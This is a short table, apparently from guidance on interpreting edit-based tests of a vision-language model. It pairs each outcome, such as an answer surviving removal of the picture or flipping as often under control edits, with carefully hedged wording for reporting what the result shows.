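| The answer stays when the tester removes the picture, with no other edit | "The model did not need the picture to give this answer. It may still have used it." |
| The answer changes to the right one, and control edits seldom change it | "On these pairs, the answers followed the edit." |
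| The answer changes to a wrong one, and control edits seldom change it | "The model responded to the edit but did not reach the right answer." |
| The answer changes about as often after control edits | "The answers were unstable, so the flip rate is not evidence that the model responded to the edited detail." |
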